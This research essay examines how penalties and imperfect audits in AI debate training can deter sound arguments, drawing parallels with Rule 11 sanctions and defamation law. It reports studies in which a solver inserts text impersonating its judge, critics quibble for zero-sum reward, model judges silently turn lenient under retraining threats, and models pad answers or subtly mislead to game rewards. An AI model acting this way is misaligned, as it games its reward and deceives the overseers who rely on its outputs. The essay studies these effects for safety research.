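Stricter proof makes penalties rarer as well as larger. In the first table, a debater that keeps making flawed arguments is penalized once every 59 arguments at a threshold of 1, once every 315 at a threshold of 3, and once every 2,198 at a threshold of 4. This makes the average penalty even harder to learn. Under GRPO, which can cancel out the size of the penalty, moving the threshold from 1 to 3 would remove about four-fifths of the flags on flawed arguments, and a larger penalty couldn't make up for the loss.

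If training becomes unstable with penalties above 100, say, then trainers who audit 2% of debates can't use a threshold above 2. A threshold of 3 would require them to audit 6.3% of debates, and a threshold of 4 would require 44%. Trainers can still demand stricter proof, but only by doing more of the audits that heavy penalties were supposed to replace.

### Punishers who respond to the size of the penalty

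So far the authority has set the threshold of proof and the auditor has applied it, but human judges and juries partly set their own. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, argues that if courts convict only when they have no reasonable doubt, the probability of conviction falls as the penalty rises. Imposing the maximum penalty for every offence may then encourage crime, and penalties should instead rise with the severity of the offence.

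Trials at London's Old Bailey between 1772 and 1871 support the first part of this argument. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018) studied how juries responded when England abolished the death penalty for one offence after another, and when the American Revolution halted the transportation of convicts. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018), abolition raised the chance of conviction by 22 percentage points and the halt to transportation by about five, and both increases lasted.

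Historical juries may have changed for other reasons, so a laboratory test is useful. Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (journal version 2018), paired 144 participants, mostly students, as potential thieves and judges. Each thief could take 2,400 points meant for a children's charity. In some rounds, the donation had a 50% chance of disappearing by accident even if the thief left it alone. The judge saw only whether the money was gone, and could then fine the thief 1,200 or 3,600 points at no personal cost.

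When accidents were possible, 58% of judges chose the smaller fine when it was on offer, but only 31% chose the larger one. When accidents were impossible, the size of the fine made almost no difference (86% and 83%). Large fines evidently put judges off only when they might fall on an innocent person.

Other sessions show that this was only part of the explanation. Judges in those sessions stated in advance whether they would punish for each possible number of thieves among the 12 potential thieves in the room. With nine thieves, 79.4% would impose the smaller fine and 75.8% the larger. But the larger fine also deterred theft, so the actual number of thieves fell from about nine to about five, and with five thieves only 48.5% of judges would impose it. Most of the drop from 79.4% to 48.5% came from judges' reasoning that a missing donation was more likely to be an accident when there were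 fewer thieves.

If judges had punished as often at both levels, tripling the fine would have cut theft by 22 percentage points, from 34.4% to 12.1%. Because they punished less often when the fine was larger, it cut theft by only seven points. Larger fines still deterred more theft than smaller ones, so the experiment supports a weaker version of Andreoni's claim, in which heavy penalties lose some of their deterrent effect but don't backfire.

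*Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* (Baumann and Friehe, 2015) found less sign that larger fines make people reluctant to punish. In a similar game with 504 participants, the punisher saw a coloured ball that indicated, with varying reliability, whether a theft had taken place. Punishers responded strongly to the reliability of the evidence but not significantly to the size of the fine. Each participant saw only one size of fine, whereas those in the other experiment saw both, which may have drawn their attention to the difference. When the theft did little harm, however, thieves still went unpunished more often under the larger fine.

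Judges also differ widely in their willingness to punish. In an earlier experiment with 192 participants, Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel (2014) found that 20% of judges never punished and 4% always did. In their model, a larger fine backfires if enough judges are strongly averse to punishing the innocent.

An auditor's reluctance to impose heavy penalties isn't necessarily bad for honest debaters. If an auditor with the scores from the first table demanded odds of guilt in proportion to the penalty, starting from a threshold of 1 at a penalty of 60, it would raise its threshold to about 2.2 at a penalty of 600. The expected penalty would rise from 1.0 to 5.3 for a flawed argument but stay at 0.19 for a sound one. Andreoni's reversal comes only at extreme penalties, with the expected penalty for a flawed argument falling from 11.6 at a penalty of 6,000 to 8.5 at 60,000.

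An auditor like this raises the proof threshold without being told to, which is half of what Kaplow proposes. Guttel and Teichman (2012), in *Criminal Sanctions in the Defense of the Innocent*, recommend using this effect deliberately, by setting mandatory penalties large enough to make courts insist on solid proof. So Andreoni and Kaplow disagree largely about who controls the threshold. Kaplow's authority raises it by a chosen amount and adjusts the penalty to match, whereas Andreoni's raises the penalty and has to accept whatever threshold the court then adopts.

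### Whether model auditors would hold back

Model auditors respond to consequences, but not as Andreoni's courts do. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models judge whether 1,520 responses were safe. Some prompts added a sentence about what would happen to the model that wrote the response. When that sentence said that low scores would lead to retraining, the judges became more lenient. For example, the share that Qwen2.5-72B flagged fell from 38.7% to 32.7% for subtly harmful responses on one benchmark, and from 10.0% to 7.3% for harmless ones. That looks like a slightly higher evidence threshold, and it raises β/α from about 3.9 to 4.5.

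But the leniency didn't grow with the severity of the consequence. DeepSeek-R1 flagged subtly harmful responses 7.1 points less often when low scores meant retraining, but only 2.3 points less often when they meant permanent shutdown. The largest drop, 9.8 points, came when high scores meant the model would be released to millions of users, which ought to have made a judge stricter. DeepSeek-R1 never mentioned the consequences in its written reasoning, so trainers who read it wouldn't have noticed the change.

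Other studies suggest that models are less reluctant than people. In *Outraged AI* (2025), language models punished unfair divisions of money more often than humans did, and were generally less sensitive to what the punishment cost them. In *Judge AI* (2026), a GPT model deciding criminal appeals followed precedent whether or not the defendant was sympathetic, while human judges were more likely to uphold the conviction of an unsympathetic defendant. Neither study varied the size of a penalty that might fall on an innocent party, so both are only indirect evidence. Trainers can also hide the size of the penalty from the auditor, which courts usually can't do with whoever decides the case.

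Hiding the penalty wouldn't prevent the other effect in the experiment by Feess and colleagues, in which judges punished less because theft had become rare. An auditor told to flag any argument that is "probably flawed" should likewise flag less readily as flawed arguments become rare. If half of the arguments it sees are flawed, that instruction means a threshold of 1 in the first table. Once the penalty has reduced that share to 5%, the same instruction means a threshold of about 2.5, and the detection rate falls from 84% to 32%. The smallest penalty that deters flawed arguments then rises from 59 to about 157, so a penalty of 90, which was adequate at the start of training, no longer deters them.

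## How trained debaters retreat to short, simple or evasive claims

Once the penalty exceeds its ceiling, a debater replaces its sound complex argument with the simple alternative. The earlier calculations gave every simple alternative a value of zero and assumed that auditors never flag one. But a debater can retreat in several ways, and some are much worse for the trainers than others.

### Three kinds of retreat

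A debater can give a shorter argument for the same conclusion, defend a weaker conclusion, or make a claim too vague for anyone to disprove. A shorter argument may be an improvement, because a sound short argument is easier to check and auditors are less likely to flag it by mistake. A weaker conclusion leaves out part of what the judge wanted to know, and a vague claim may leave out all of it.

Suppose the question is whether a program ever deletes a user's file without asking first. The program deletes files in 60 places, and each works differently, so the only sound argument that it always asks first has 60 steps.

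A debater could shorten this argument by checking 12 of the 60 places and asserting that the other 48 are similar. An auditor would be right to flag that gap as fatal, because filling it would take most of the original argument. But if all 60 deletions went through one function that asks for confirmation first, a three-step argument would be sound, and better than the long one. So when arguments get shorter during training, trainers need to check that they are still sound before judging whether the change is good or bad.

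If 12 of the 60 places handle photos, the debater could retreat to a weaker conclusion and show in 12 steps that the program never deletes a photo without asking. That conclusion is true, and useful to someone who only cares about photos. The debater could also say that the program treats users' files with appropriate care, which is too vague for an auditor to check.

To see how much information each retreat loses, suppose each place independently has a 2% chance of being unsafe. Before the debate, a user should be about 30% confident that the program always asks. The full argument, if sound, settles the question. The claim about photos raises the user's confidence to 38%, and the vague claim leaves it at 30%, because a debater could say the same about almost any program.

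Now suppose the judge always accepts the full argument, accepts the photo claim 80% of the time and accepts the vague claim 70% of the time. With one debate in fifty audited, and the earlier auditor who wrongly objects to 0.5% of sound steps, the debater's average reward is as follows:

| Answer | False-flag rate | No penalty | Penalty of 40 | Penalty of 70 | Penalty of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
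| Full argument, 60 steps | 26% | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Photos only, 12 steps | 5.8% | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Vague claim | 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The debater makes the full argument at penalties up to about 50. From there to about 86 it makes the photo claim, which gives the trainers only part of the answer, and above that it makes the vague claim, which gives them none of it.

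### How training produces a retreat

Training favours answers that score above average, so if auditors wrongly flag long arguments more often than short ones, long arguments will score worse on average and become rarer. This can happen without the debater fearing the penalty or understanding its cause, whereas a doctor who turns away risky patients is usually afraid of a lawsuit.

Training also discourages any feature that flagged arguments share, even one that didn't cause the flags. Length is the obvious candidate. Unusual methods may be another, since some graders mark down solutions that differ from the one they expect. Specific claims may be a third. A debater that correctly says the program deletes files in 60 places loses S if an auditor miscounts and gets 61. It could avoid that risk by saying "many places", which gives the auditor no number to check.

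Rare, heavy penalties can make a debater retreat to vague claims, depending on how the training method uses the scores. Suppose trainers sample eight answers to the question about deleted files, four full arguments and four vague claims, and the penalty for a flagged answer is 100. In about 98% of such groups, auditors flag nothing and the full arguments score 0.3 more than the vague claims. In the other 2%, a flagged argument scores −99. If the training method uses the raw scores, the 2% outweigh the rest and the debater retreats to vague claims.

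Under GRPO, which largely cancels the effect of a penalty's size, the full arguments get a training signal of +1 in 98% of groups and an average of about −0.4 in the other 2%. The debater therefore keeps making them, but it would keep making flawed arguments for the same reason.

A debater can also retreat when auditors make no mistakes. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on factual questions with a score of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, many groups of responses contained wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers. Abstaining always scores above average in such a group, so training encouraged it even on questions that the model might have learned to answer. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". If the model abstains on everything, every response gets the same score and the model stops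 learning.

The same thing could easily happen in debate. Before a debater learns to write sound complex arguments, most of its attempts will contain flaws, and auditors will be right to flag them. A heavy penalty at that stage could teach it to make vague claims instead.

### What debate training has produced so far

The mathematics study by Kenton and colleagues, published in August 2026, is the most detailed account of how debate training changes arguments. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when it trained on the true answers. The judge model scored 66.7% when it tried the problems itself, so the trained solver was stronger than its judge.

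The solver had little room to retreat, because each problem had a definite answer, its instructions said that all the questions were solvable, and a solution without a final answer lost reward. It still evaded some problems by declaring them flawed. Without a critic, this was one of several habits that earned high rewards for wrong answers. Another was inserting text that impersonated the judge or the critic, which appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, the solver declared problems flawed only occasionally. The habit came from the judge's leniency and not from false flags, since no penalty was pushing the solver towards it.

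The critic also conceded less as training went on. Its default instructions were to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, and it often did so early in training but rarely by the end. A prompt that asked for the strongest case against the solution led to the same behaviour. The critic either pointed out steps that the solver had skipped or quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers.

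Quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes. But each vote was worth an eighth of a point, so even a quibble that fell short of a majority could lower the solver's reward. The critic quibbled here because the reward was zero-sum, so it gained from every vote it took from the solver, whether or not the solution was right.

Critics can be vague as well. In one transcript from a run with a weakened judge, the critic named no error and asked the judge to look carefully at a correct derivative, so the solver had nothing specific to refute. Training may not have caused this, though, because one of the team's prompts told the critic to do much the same when it couldn't find a mistake.

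Two of the team's rules affected arguments more directly. The first required the judge to reject any solution that relied on an advanced published result without proving it in full. This would fail some sound solutions and push a solver towards elementary methods. The second penalised critiques over the word limit, and this penalty, rather than any mistake by the judge, made the critiques shorter. Peak accuracy was similar with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that such limits can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

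The study varied the judge's strength, the number of rounds and the debaters' instructions. It had no audits and no separate penalty for a flawed argument, so it can't show whether such penalties make debaters retreat. Mathematics problems may also be poorly suited to detecting a retreat, because a debater that must give a single final answer can shorten its argument but can't easily weaken its conclusion or make it vague. Tests on these problems could therefore miss much of the harm that penalties would do on open-ended questions.

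### Accurate statements that mislead

A debater can also mislead a judge without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater does so correctly but picks evidence which also hints that neglected maintenance caused the damage, although nobody asked the judge to assess the cause.

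Holland and colleagues' mathematical version uses a debate about a long computation. At each step, one debater reports how likely the next result is, and the other can challenge the report. The judge checks a challenged report by sampling and has to allow for small errors. A debater with a hidden aim can shift every report slightly in one direction. Holland and colleagues prove that a small enough shift changes that debater's chance of winning by little more than one percentage point. But the information conveyed by the shifts grows with the number of steps and with the square of the shift.

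These shifts are tiny, at most about 0.0004 in a reported probability, so it would take a very long debate for them to add up to much. Holland and colleagues also propose a defence that lets the opponent challenge the average error over many recent steps, though it gives the judge more work. A window of 256 steps would catch only the largest of these shifts, and smaller ones would need a longer window. An honest debater defending a true claim would still win at least 60% of the time, while a debater that kept making shifts large enough to catch would win less than 1% of the time.

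This result about a debater with a hidden aim is theoretical, and the researchers didn't train any models. But the same difficulty applies to audits. An auditor who checks whether each step is true will pass the claim about photos, although a careless user may take it to mean that all files are safe. Heavy penalties could encourage true but misleading claims, because a debater trying to mislead the judge risks S if it uses a false step and nothing if it uses well-chosen true ones.

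### Rewards for accuracy and the loss of detail

The closest evidence about detail comes from experiments that train models to write accurate long answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used a checker that splits an answer into separate claims and searches the web for evidence. Their starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged 23.5 supported claims per answer, or 45% of its claims.

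The model first wrote ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions, and was then trained to imitate the answer to each question with the highest share of supported claims. The share rose to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims fell by about a quarter, to 17.5. This is expected when training rewards a share, because an answer can reach 100% by stating a single safe fact.

Next they used reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps generating new answers and learns from their scores. The results were quite different:

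| Reward | Share supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

Rewarding accuracy alone increased the number of supported facts, but another model, acting as judge, rated the answers lower. Adding a reward for detail made them worse still, because the model being trained padded them with true but general statements. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, it said he was an immigration attorney and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. A debater could retreat in the same way by making a long, accurate argument that barely addresses the question, and trainers who watched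 only for shorter answers would miss it.

In these experiments, the problem came from what the reward measured, and it largely went away when the researchers added a reward for relevance. They didn't vary the checker's error rate or the size of a penalty.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (2023), a model retreated even more crudely. When it was rewarded only for factual explanations, it began to repeat itself, since repetition is an easy way to produce factual statements. When it was also rewarded for varied wording, it left its explanations unfinished. Here too the fault lay in the reward, which omitted something the researchers wanted.

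Trimming an answer can also improve it. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) examines rewards that count how many required points an answer covers, which give a model a reason to pad. It added a second reward that required every part of the answer to be both correct and necessary. This reduced exploitation of the first reward and improved the balance between coverage and overall quality. Here too, the improvement came from changing what the reward measured.

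### Penalties and abstention

Saying "I don't know" is the simplest retreat, and experiments on it come closest to separating the effect of grader error from that of the size of the penalty. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer factual questions using retrieved documents. They used the same scores as Gao and colleagues: 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% while right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, so penalizing errors doesn't have to reduce the share of right answers.

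They then changed the score for abstaining, which works like changing the penalty for errors. Scores of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to confidence thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%.

| Score for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Changing the incentive from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1 points. Changing it from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by another 3.6 points but right answers by 6.1 points. If a right answer does as much good as a wrong one does harm, the second change is a measured case of overdeterrence. The grader stayed the same, so the size of the incentive caused it.

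In a separate test, Wei and colleagues kept the original scores but replaced the language-model grader with a simple rule-based checker. The trained model then abstained on about 96% of questions and got essentially none of the rest right. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the checker's signal. They don't give its error rates, but a rule-based checker probably rejects many right answers that use unexpected wording. If it rejected a third of them, a model would have to be more than 75% confident for answering to beat abstaining, and if it rejected more than half, even a model that was certain should abstain. The penalty was only 1, so a bad enough grader can make a model abstain almost entirely even when the penalty is light.

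Gao and colleagues got worse results with the same scores when they trained the same Llama model on questions from the NaturalQuestions collection. When wrong answers and abstentions both scored 0, the model got 56.3% right and never abstained. When wrong answers lost a point, it got 34.9% right and abstained on 53.6%, so it evidently abstained on many questions that it could have learned to answer. With the fewest questions per training step, it soon abstained on everything.

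The model also became more cautious on tasks outside its training. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, it abstained on 28.1% of questions, up from 2.1% before training, and its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. It lost no accuracy on easier school mathematics. Similarly, a debater that learns to avoid long arguments on questions where auditors often err may also avoid them where auditors are reliable.

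The penalty and the way training compares answers caused this loss. Gao and colleagues kept the same grader but scored abstaining as low as a wrong answer whenever at least one answer in the group was right. They also began training with a mixture of these scores and the penalty-free scores. The model then got 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong, compared with 43.7% wrong without any penalty. It also got more right than it had under the fixed penalty.

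### Rewards for steps and for legibility

Whether rewards for individual steps shorten reasoning depends on how trainers combine the scores. In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), a model earned a reward for a correct answer plus the average factuality score of its sentences. If each step scores 1 or 0 and an auditor wrongly objects to 0.5% of sound steps, averaging gives a sound argument of any length an expected score of 0.995. Multiplying the step scores, as in *Right Is Not Enough*, would give a sound 10-step argument an expected score of 0.95 and a sound 60-step argument only 0.74, which discourages length. Averaging still rewards a model for leaving out any step that is more likely than the others to draw an objection.

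No one seems to have published a measurement of step-level rewards shortening a model's reasoning. The nearest result is from an experiment without a critic, in which Kenton and colleagues had the solver write numbered steps, limited the length of each, and deducted points for breaking the format. Accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary version without a critic and then fell faster. They suspect that the solver spent effort on the format that would otherwise have gone into the mathematics. If so, the format requirement caused the worse accuracy, and neither grader error nor a penalty for flaws contributed.

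An older line of work aimed to make arguments easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained small "verifier" models to predict whether a solution was correct. They also trained "helpful" provers to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and "sneaky" provers to write incorrect ones that it would also accept. As training went on, people with limited time got better at judging the helpful provers' solutions and worse at judging the sneaky provers' solutions.

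The helpful provers retreated in a good way, to arguments that were easier to check but reached the same conclusion. They had to be correct as well as convincing, so a weaker or vaguer answer wouldn't have helped them. The reward for convincing a weak checker produced this change without any heavy penalty. The same reward also made the sneaky provers more persuasive, so a change in style can help dishonest arguments as much as honest ones.

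### The experiment that is still missing

None of these studies varied audit error and penalty size together in debate training, and such an experiment may well not exist yet. Wei and colleagues varied the grader and the incentive to abstain in separate tests, and their models answered questions without an opponent.

Researchers who change one factor at a time could easily miss the combined effect of the penalty and the false-flag rate. In the running example, the penalty ceiling is 300 if auditors flag 5% of sound arguments and 60 if they flag 25%. Suppose researchers start with a penalty of 50 and a false-flag rate of 5%. The debater should keep making the sound argument if they raise only the penalty, to 200, or only the false-flag rate, to 25%. It should retreat if they raise both, because the penalty of 200 would then exceed the ceiling of 60.

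## How courts have punished bad arguments, and what was lost

Nobody has yet penalized AI debaters for unsound arguments, but courts have done something similar to lawyers. In 1983, a change to Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern non-criminal cases in the US federal courts, required judges to penalize lawyers for unsound arguments. A 1993 change made the penalties optional and gave lawyers a chance to withdraw an argument first. Researchers studied the rule closely throughout, but they learned far more about the arguments lawyers made than about the ones lawyers dropped.

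### From wilful deceit to careless argument

Since 1938, lawyers have vouched for the documents they file in federal court by signing them. Under the original Rule 11, a judge could discipline a lawyer only for a wilful violation, and judges hardly ever did. *An Empirical Study of Rule 11 Sanctions* (Kassin, 1985) cites a count of reported cases from 1938 to 1976, which found that parties invoked the rule in 19 cases and courts penalized lawyers in three.

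The 1983 version of Rule 11 removed the need to show wilfulness. Under the text reprinted in Stott's *Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11* (1993), a lawyer who signed a document certified that, after "reasonable inquiry", it was "well grounded in fact" and rested on existing law or on a good-faith argument for changing it. This standard was objective, because a lawyer who sincerely believed a bad argument but hadn't checked it properly still broke the rule. A judge who found a violation had to impose a penalty, called a sanction, and usually ordered the offender to pay some of the other side's legal costs. Sanctions became far more common. Kritzer and Zemans, in *Local Legal Culture and the Control of Litigation*, put the number of reported cases in which trial judges imposed them between 1983 and 1989 at 379.

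The words about changing the law nominally protected novel claims, but a lawyer with a new legal theory couldn't be sure that a judge would see it as a good-faith argument rather than a mistake about existing law. Lawyers had a similar problem with facts, because the evidence for a true claim is often in the opponent's files, which a lawyer can demand to see only after filing. *The Case Against the Lawsuit Abuse Reduction Act of 2011* (Hoffman, 2011) quotes a dissenting judge in a case that depended on what an employer knew about an employee's past: "no information until litigation, but no litigation without information". An AI debater is in the same position when it relies on a true lemma that it can't yet prove.

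By 1990, the rule had drawn so many complaints that the judges' committee on civil rules reviewed it. According to Stott, the problems the committee wanted to address included that fear of sanctions could deter novel legal claims, and that lawyers might have a reason to keep defending a position after discovering it was wrong.

### Judges who read the same case

Sanctions are more likely to deter good arguments if judges can't agree on which arguments are bad. Kassin tested whether judges agree in a study for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. He sent case summaries to 474 trial judges, and 292 replied. Each judge read one of ten summaries, two to four pages long and adapted from real cases in which one side had asked for sanctions. The judge then said whether the lawyer had broken the rule and whether to award legal fees.

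In one case, a deputy sheriff sued after losing his job without a hearing. Of the 32 judges who read the case, 12 thought the lawsuit was a wilful violation, nine thought it was a violation but not a wilful one, and 11 saw no violation. In five of the ten cases, none of these three answers was significantly more popular than the others. Overall, 48% of judges would have awarded fees, but the share ranged from 11% in one case to 86% in another. On these figures, two judges picked at random would disagree about fees in the same case about 40% of the time, compared with 50% if they had decided by tossing coins.

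Nobody can say which judges were right, but the votes put a lower limit on their errors. Even if the majority was right about every case, an average of 31% of the judges were wrong. An average of 26% would have awarded fees in the five cases where most judges would have refused them, and an average of 64% would have awarded them in the other five. In audit terms, the false-flag rate α is 26% and the detection rate β is 64%, so β/α is about 2.5. The running example requires a ratio of at least 3.3, so auditors like these would leave no room for a penalty. Somebody had asked for sanctions in all of Kassin's cases, so judges would presumably do better on an ordinary sample.

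Many judges still looked for fault, although the new rule no longer required a violation to be wilful. Of the judges who saw a wilful violation committed in bad faith, 98% would have awarded fees, compared with 85% of those who saw a wilful violation by a lawyer who meant well and 61% of those who saw an honest, unintended violation. The rule required some sanction in all three situations.

The judges were also poor at predicting one another. On average, those who would have awarded fees thought 63% of their local colleagues would do the same, while those who would have refused thought only 14% would award fees. If judges can't predict how other judges will rule, lawyers probably can't either.

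The Federal Judicial Center's *Special issue on Rule 11* (1991) describes a later study of real rulings, drawn from 55,328 cases in five federal districts, 980 of which involved the rule. When ruling on sanctions, one Arizona judge imposed them 57% of the time and another never did. But the judges had different cases before them, so this is weaker evidence of disagreement than Kassin's.

The same study found some clear false flags. In published decisions from 1984 to 1989, appeal courts upheld 108 sanctions and reversed 69. In about 13 of the reversals, the appeal court found that the sanctioned claim or defence had merit. Published decisions probably exaggerate the problem, because courts may be more inclined to publish a reversal. In the case files from the five districts, appeal courts had reversed only four sanctions, though 39 appeals were still pending.

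### Claims that nobody brought

The complaint about novel claims is harder to test, because a claim that nobody brings leaves no record. When the Federal Judicial Center asked judges whether Rule 11 had impeded the development of the law, 5% of the 503 who answered said yes. In the five districts, one of its researchers also read the file of every civil rights case in which a judge had imposed sanctions. He concluded that none of the sanctioned arguments was a good-faith argument for changing the law.

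One of the more persuasive arguments came from a divorced mother who wanted to move her children to another county. Her former husband, a state legislator, used a state law that gave legislators almost automatic postponements, and she challenged that law in federal court. The judge imposed $1,500 in sanctions because her side had missed a decision that required her to exhaust her remedies in state court first. The sanction was arguably correct, but another lawyer with a similar client might conclude only that challenging such laws is dangerous, much as training can discourage any feature that flagged arguments share.

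Judges and case files can show only what happened to claims that lawyers filed, so Kritzer and Zemans surveyed lawyers in 11 federal districts in 1991. They analysed the answers of 2,421 who practised mainly in one of those districts. In the previous year, 7.7% had worked on a case in which a court imposed sanctions. Because of the rule, 29.7% had changed how they handled a case even though neither the judge nor the opponent had mentioned the rule, and 18.3% had "declined" a case.

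These figures don't count lost claims. A lawyer who changed course might have dropped a good claim or might only have done more research, which was the purpose of the rule. Declining a case could mean advising a client not to pursue a lawsuit that had some merit, advising a client to settle, or turning away a client whose case may have been hopeless. Hoffman reports that in the same survey, nearly 20% of lawyers had become warier of bringing meritorious cases for fear that a judge would misapply the rule. That result comes closer to measuring chilling, but the lawyers were judging the merit of their own cases, and a wary lawyer may still file.

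Even a measured fall in the number of lawsuits wouldn't have shown whether the missing ones were sound or groundless. The new rule also took effect in every federal court on the same day, so no federal district remained under the old rule for comparison.

Critics thought that civil rights lawyers suffered most. Hoffman cites an early study in which civil rights cases made up 22.3% of published Rule 11 cases but only 7.6% of all cases filed. In the 1991 study of case files, the rule came up in an estimated 3.6% to 6.9% of civil rights cases, depending on the district, compared with 2.4% to 3.5% of contract cases. But when judges ruled on sanctions against represented civil rights plaintiffs or their lawyers, they imposed them only 7% to 26% of the time, compared with 22% to 33% for everyone else. Civil rights lawyers evidently faced more accusations, and although judges upheld a smaller share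 of them, the lawyers still had to spend time answering the ones that failed.

Opponents had good reason to make accusations, because most sanctions were payments to them. In the Federal Judicial Center's *Rule 11*, the full report on the study, 38% of judges said at least half of the requests for sanctions were themselves groundless. Debaters that can trigger audits without losing anything have the same incentive.

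### Time to withdraw

The 1993 revision kept the objective standard but softened the consequences. The 1983 text said that a judge who found a violation "shall" impose a sanction. The revision changed "shall" to "may", wording that first appeared in the committee's 1992 draft. Under the "safe harbour" rule, a party that wants sanctions must first send its request to the opponent, who then has 21 days to withdraw or correct the challenged argument without penalty. Sanctions must be no larger than deterrence requires. A lawyer may now make a factual claim without evidence if the lawyer discloses this and further investigation is likely to produce evidence.

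Two years later, in *Report of a Survey Concerning Rule 11, Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, Shapard, Cort and colleagues asked judges and lawyers about the trade-off between deterring groundless claims and protecting meritorious ones.

| Opinion of the revised rule | Judges | Plaintiffs' lawyers | Defendants' lawyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It should deter more groundless filings, even if it deters some meritorious ones | 32% | 11% | 37% |
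| It is right as it stands | 52% | 41% | 37% |
| It should deter fewer meritorious filings, even if it lets through some groundless ones | 7% | 27% | 12% |
| No such rule is needed | 4% | 12% | 4% |

Plaintiffs' lawyers, who decide whether to bring a claim, worried most that sanctions would deter good ones, and judges, who never see the claims that lawyers drop, worried least. Self-interest may explain part of the difference, since plaintiffs' lawyers were also the most likely to be sanctioned. But trainers who look only at the arguments their debaters make could, like judges, underestimate how many good arguments are lost.

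Judges later strongly supported the revision. For *Report of a Survey of United States District Judges' Experiences and Views*, Rauma and Willging (2005) wrote to 400 judges, of whom 278 replied. The revised rule was preferred by 87%, the 1983 version by 5%, and a bill in Congress that would have made sanctions mandatory again and abolished the safe harbour by 4%. But in the 1991 study, 80% of judges wanted to keep the 1983 version, so judges seem to like whichever rule they have. Also, more than half of the 2005 respondents had joined the bench after the start of 1992, so they had little or no experience of applying the old rule.

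The longer-serving judges' answers are better evidence. Only 7% of them thought they saw more groundless litigation than before the revision, while 25% thought they saw less. Forty-five percent said the safe harbour had reduced Rule 11 activity, and only 5% said it had increased it. These are impressions, not counts, but they suggest that the softer rule deterred groundless litigation nearly as well as the old one.

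One reason may be that sanctions had never been the main check on groundless litigation. In the 1991 survey, 51% of judges rated prompt rulings on requests to dismiss a case as "very effective" against it, and only 23% said the same of Rule 11 sanctions. A bad argument that loses quickly gains its author little, so it hardly needs a penalty as well. Trainers can't rely on obfuscated arguments losing quickly, because the judge of a debate can't tell that they ought to lose.

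### True statements that are hard to prove

Defamation law, which penalizes false statements that damage someone's reputation, raises the same problem for speech. In *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that a law against unlawful speech will also deter some lawful speech, because courts make mistakes and nobody can be certain how they will rule. Some people will withhold a true statement because it may be hard to prove, a jury may misjudge the evidence, and even a successful defence costs money.

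American constitutional law treats suppressing lawful speech as a worse mistake than tolerating unlawful speech. Schauer argued that, since courts can't avoid both, they should adopt rules under which most of their mistakes will favour the speaker. Kaplow later weighed the same two losses in his theory of chilling, but didn't assume that either is generally worse.

The Supreme Court had already adopted a rule of the kind Schauer defended. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the newspaper had printed an advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King that contained several small errors, such as the number of times the police had arrested him. An Alabama jury awarded $500,000 to a Montgomery city commissioner whom the advertisement didn't name. The Supreme Court threw out the award, reasoning that critics of officials might keep quiet about things that were true because they doubted they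 could prove them in court. Since then, a public official suing for libel has had to prove that the statement was false and that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

Suppose a newspaper would gain $10,000 by publishing a true story about an official, but has a 3% chance of failing to prove it in court and having to pay $500,000. The expected loss is $15,000, so the newspaper drops the story. If the official must also prove the newspaper was at fault, and this cuts the chance of a wrongful verdict to 0.3%, the expected loss falls to $1,500 and the newspaper publishes.

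A fault requirement protects speakers who make honest mistakes, but it leaves the people they harm without compensation. A strict enough requirement can leave a penalty with almost no force, as the original Rule 11 did by requiring wilfulness. The 1983 revision moved in the opposite direction from *Sullivan* by making lawyers liable for honest but careless arguments. No one knows how much true speech *Sullivan* saved, because stories that newspapers drop are as hard to count as lawsuits that lawyers never file.

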